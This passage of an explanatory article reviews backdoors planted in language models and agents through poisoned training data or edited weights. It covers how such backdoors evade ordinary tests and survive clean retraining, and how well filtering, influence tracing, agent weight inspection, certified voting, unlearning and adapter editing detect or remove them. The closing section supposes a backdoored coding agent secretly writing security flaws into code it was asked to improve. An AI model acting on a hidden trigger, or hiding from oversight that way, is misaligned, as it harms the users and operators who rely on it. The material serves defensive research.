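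The two columns also show that the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every prompt containing the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. A tester who suspects a particular trigger should therefore try it in many different prompts, since repeating one prompt may never reveal it.

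Clean training hardly affected the backdoor with the ordinary trigger. The 92.7% rate fell to 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 91.3% after the second. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, and no poisoned model wrote the attacker's command in response to any of 300 ordinary requests.

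The success rate rose with model size, which is worrying because commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. But Hu and colleagues could not afford to train at that scale, and the trend may not continue. Results also varied a good deal between training runs. For the middle-sized model, the 51.9% is an average of runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Half a million poisoned documents is also a large number. With only 2,500, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model still wrote the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run with the rare string, so it doesn't show that 2,500 documents could produce a rate close to the 92.7% for ordinary text.

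### Examining the training data

Developers can try to keep poison out of the data by preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web pages less weight and screening documents for suspicious content, but the screening has to be very thorough. A filter that caught 99% of half a million poisoned documents would miss 5,000, twice the number used in the smallest experiment. If the same filter wrongly rejected 1% of the clean text, it would discard about a billion tokens, ten times as many as in all the poison. Poison that reads like ordinary prose is also hard for a filter to detect.

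Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus may also make the attacker's task look harder than it is. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler backdoors in which roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough, regardless of the size of the corpus. If that holds more generally, collecting more clean data won't weaken the attack.

Clustering looks for groups of examples that don't belong with the rest. The method of Jin, Sun and Rinard divides the data into groups such that training on one group doesn't help the model with the others. Poisoned images tend to form such a group, because learning that a sticker changes the meaning of a stop sign doesn't help a model read ordinary signs. In their experiments with image classifiers, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Web text is much more varied than traffic signs, and many harmless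 documents will also form small groups of their own.

A developer can also work backwards from a behaviour to the examples that taught it. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour φ would change if one training example z counted for slightly more:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on that example. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would move, where H describes how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as they change in each direction. ∇φ then converts that movement into a change in the behaviour.

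If φ is the model's response to a single prompt, the method often picks out training examples that merely share words with that prompt. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure φ inside the model. They take a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a concept such as malice, and look for the training examples that most strengthen the activations in that direction.

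This works well when the defender knows what to look for. In one experiment, Kowal and colleagues ranked a real collection of chat transcripts by how likely each was to make a model malicious. The best result came from a simpler related method, which only checks how closely each example's activations match the direction. A model trained on the safest 5% of the transcripts followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice instead of 2.3.

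A dormant backdoor is harder to trace because the defender hasn't yet observed any bad behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tried a way round this on a toy sleeper agent, a 33-million-parameter model that wrote simple stories but produced hateful or all-capitals text when its trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after the poisoned training, on both clean and poisoned data, and picked out those that appeared only because of that training. Then they ranked the training examples by their influence on those features.

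The ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. This measure averages the ranking's precision as the defender works down the list and finds more of the poisoned examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of examples that are poisoned. The method required no information about the trigger or what the backdoor did.

The setting was favourable, however. The researchers had a copy of the model from before the poisoning, a clean dataset, and a separate dataset known to contain the poison. A developer whose pretraining data were poisoned has none of these. The poisoned examples were also about as conspicuous as possible, because they openly contained both the trigger and the hateful response.

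Tracing is also slow. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the work of estimating H. At that rate, a million examples would take almost two weeks and a billion documents about 37 years, although a developer could divide the work among many machines. The simpler method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were on a subject far from the behaviour they caused, as when wrong answers to maths problems made a model malicious in general. Tracing is therefore most practical after an incident, when the developer has a behaviour to start from, or on the smaller datasets used late in training.

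### Examining the weights

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that someone who can alter a model's stored weights can give it a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. The attack involves no poisoned data, but the study is relevant here because it also tested whether AI agents could find the edits by inspecting the weights.

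The paper behind the announcement, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), describes the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. An agent had up to two hours per model and could inspect its weights and run it. The agent had no copy of the original weights and no hint about the trigger or where to look. It could call the model tampered or clean, or give no verdict.

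| Verdict | Astra, 114 edited models | Astra, 103 clean models | Opus 5.5, 114 edited models | Opus 5.5, 103 clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 83 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 47 | 96 |
| No decision | 31 | 102 | 3 | 5 |

Finding 83 of 114 edits (72.8%) with one false alarm is impressive for agents that had nothing to compare the weights with. But neither agent could show that a model was safe. Astra never called a model clean. Opus 5.5 called 93% of the clean models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones, so its clean verdict cuts the odds that a model is edited by only a little more than half.

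How often Astra's alarms are correct depends on how common edited models are. If 100 of 10,000 shared models contained such an edit, then at the rates in the test Astra would flag about 73 of them along with about 96 clean models, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm among 103 clean models.

The researchers also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights, some inspired by the agents' analyses. One checks whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models but wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Among the same 10,000 models, it would flag about 91 edited ones and more than 950 clean ones, so it is better suited to choosing models for closer inspection than to rejecting them outright.

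All the edited models were made by applying one family of edits to three base models, and the detector's training and test sets both included models from that family. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit. A backdoor learned from poisoned text may be spread across far more weights, and these results provide little evidence about whether an agent could find it.

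Defenders can detect these backdoors much more easily if they have the original weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that legitimate fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared original before use and after each update. Pogorelec also quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who explains that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Microsoft had not observed attackers using the technique.

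Comparing a model's weights with the original can only reveal what changed after the original was made. If the poison entered during pretraining, the original contains the backdoor too, and the two sets of weights may match. Digital signatures have the same limit, since they can confirm who released a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was clean when released.

Some defences inspect activations while the model is in use, because a trigger can cause a sudden spike in parts of an adapter that normally show little activity. The defender does not need to find the trigger in advance, since the attacker eventually has to supply it, but still has to know what normal activity looks like and monitor every prompt.

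### Guarantees built into training

Inspection can always miss something. A certified bound is a proof that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change a particular answer, whether or not anyone finds it.

One way to get such a bound is to divide the training examples into separate groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. The vote across time periods that Wang and Feizi proposed applies this method to dated material. If each example belongs to only one group, one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for the leading answer and 60 for the runner-up. Each changed vote cuts the lead of 90 by at most two, so no set of 44 poisoned examples could have changed the result.

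The guarantee also covers prompts that contain the trigger, even if the developer doesn't know what the trigger is. If the margin is large enough, the answer is the one that models trained without the poison would have given.

But the bounds are small. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* introduced this defence in 2020. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the defence could guarantee at least half of the test answers against only nine images added to a training set of 50,000. Using more groups can strengthen the guarantee, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes.

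Certified bounds based on voting are unworkable for pretraining. Half a million poisoned documents could fall into half a million different groups, so even a unanimous vote would need more than a million models to be safe. Dividing 100 billion tokens among a million models would leave each with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, which is far too little to learn a language. Certified bounds are more realistic for small classifiers whose developers expect only a handful of bad examples.

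### Removing a backdoor by further training

When a developer suspects a backdoor, the simplest remedy is to train the model further on clean data. Experiments by Hubinger and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues suggest that this often fails. The likely reason is that training mostly changes weights that contribute to errors on the training examples. If none of these examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training tends to leave it largely intact.

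Many developers do further training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small adapter. LoRA may be especially poor at removing backdoors. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, call it notably ineffective at doing so when a poisoned model is trained on clean data.

A developer who knows the trigger can do better by adding it to ordinary prompts and training the model to answer as though it weren't there. Two papers from 2026 try to get a similar effect when the trigger is unknown. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender gives the model a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it with further training. Both backdoors may depend on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, so removing the dummy can also weaken the attacker's backdoor.

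*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that, in models with several backdoors, training that targeted only one could also remove others. This effect grew quickly as the share of training examples containing the targeted trigger rose. The paper suggests that developers add controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of also removing any backdoor an attacker has added.

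It is hard to know how far to trust this treatment. Backdoors that a model learned in similar ways are more likely to share internal mechanisms, so the treatment may work on backdoors that researchers planted but not on an attacker's. A defender who doesn't know the real trigger can't check directly whether the treatment worked. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

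### Removing a backdoor by editing the weights

Other methods edit the weights directly. Antipov (2026) reported on three backdoor removal methods in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), published on a Russian security news site on 8 November. The first, which Li and Kim published in October, cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to less than 10% without retraining the suspect weights.

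Li and Kim's method cleans adapters. An adapter adds a table of numbers, ΔW, to each part of the model that it adjusts. The method estimates the directions along which the backdoor's influence enters and leaves, then removes them from both sides:

cleaned ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

Here U holds the outgoing directions, V holds the incoming ones, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ deletes the part of a vector that lies along the directions in U and keeps the rest. For example, deleting the first direction from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The adapter keeps its useful skills if they lie mostly along other directions.

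The second method in Antipov's report steers the backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer switches that block off before using the model. In most tests this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The third method is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean version of the model. It plants different test backdoors in copies of the model, identifies the components that all the test backdoors affect, suppresses those components, and briefly retrains the model to restore its quality.

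Related methods differ mainly in what the defender must already have or know. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare an adapter with its trusted base model and steer the adapter's weights back towards normal directions. They report success against five attacks on three models, with less than 20 seconds of computation per patch. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) needs no clean model, but it assumes the defender knows the trigger, which is usually the hardest thing to find.

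Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined whether editing of this kind removes the backdoor. Their version deletes a single direction from each part of the adapter, and it reduced attack success from 60.4% to 0.0% in under five seconds. They could find the direction without the trigger by comparing the adapter's response to ordinary prompts with its response to the same prompts plus a polite phrase such as "thank you". This works because the adapter has so few internal channels that almost any added phrase changes its response mainly along its dominant direction, which the backdoor also used. The shortcut should fail when an adapter spreads the backdoor evenly over its channels, and one of the models they tested had this property.

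They then trained the cleaned adapters for one pass on five poisoned examples. Afterwards, the backdoor worked 91.7% to 100% of the time in adapters cleaned by most existing methods, including those of Li and Kim and of Huo and colleagues. The edits had blocked the backdoor's usual route but left intact much of what the adapter had learned about it, so the adapter relearned the behaviour quickly.

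This is less alarming than it sounds, because a clean model learned the backdoor just as thoroughly after a second pass through the same five examples. The remains of the old backdoor reduced the training the attacker needed by about one pass, and an attacker who can poison later training could do without that help. A developer who cleans an adapter and never trains it again may not be affected.

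Fu and Gao also propose a stronger edit, which deletes more directions and replaces them with ones that reinforce harmless behaviour. In their main test, the backdoor didn't return after one pass, but it worked 43% of the time after two. They tested this edit on very small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Deleting the whole adapter is a fallback that other models lack. If the base model is clean, this is certain to remove the adapter's backdoor, but it also removes whatever skill the adapter provided. When the poison entered during pretraining, the equivalent is to retrain the model from scratch on better data.

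### Restricting what a backdoored model can do

Hu and colleagues regard controls on the agent's actions as the more practical defence, because no inspection or repair is certain to work. Their backdoor does damage only if the computer runs the attacker's command, whatever the trigger. The operator can run the agent's commands in an isolated environment, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and block connections to unknown addresses. Microsoft gives similar advice and adds that a person should approve high-impact actions.

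These controls, like a cap on the size of updates, apply equally to a model with a perfect record. They work best when the harmful action looks different from the agent's normal work. An unexpected download is easy to block, but a coding agent with a backdoor might write a subtle security flaw into a program it was asked to improve. The agent would need no unusual permissions, and a person approving the change might not notice the flaw. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a backdoor.
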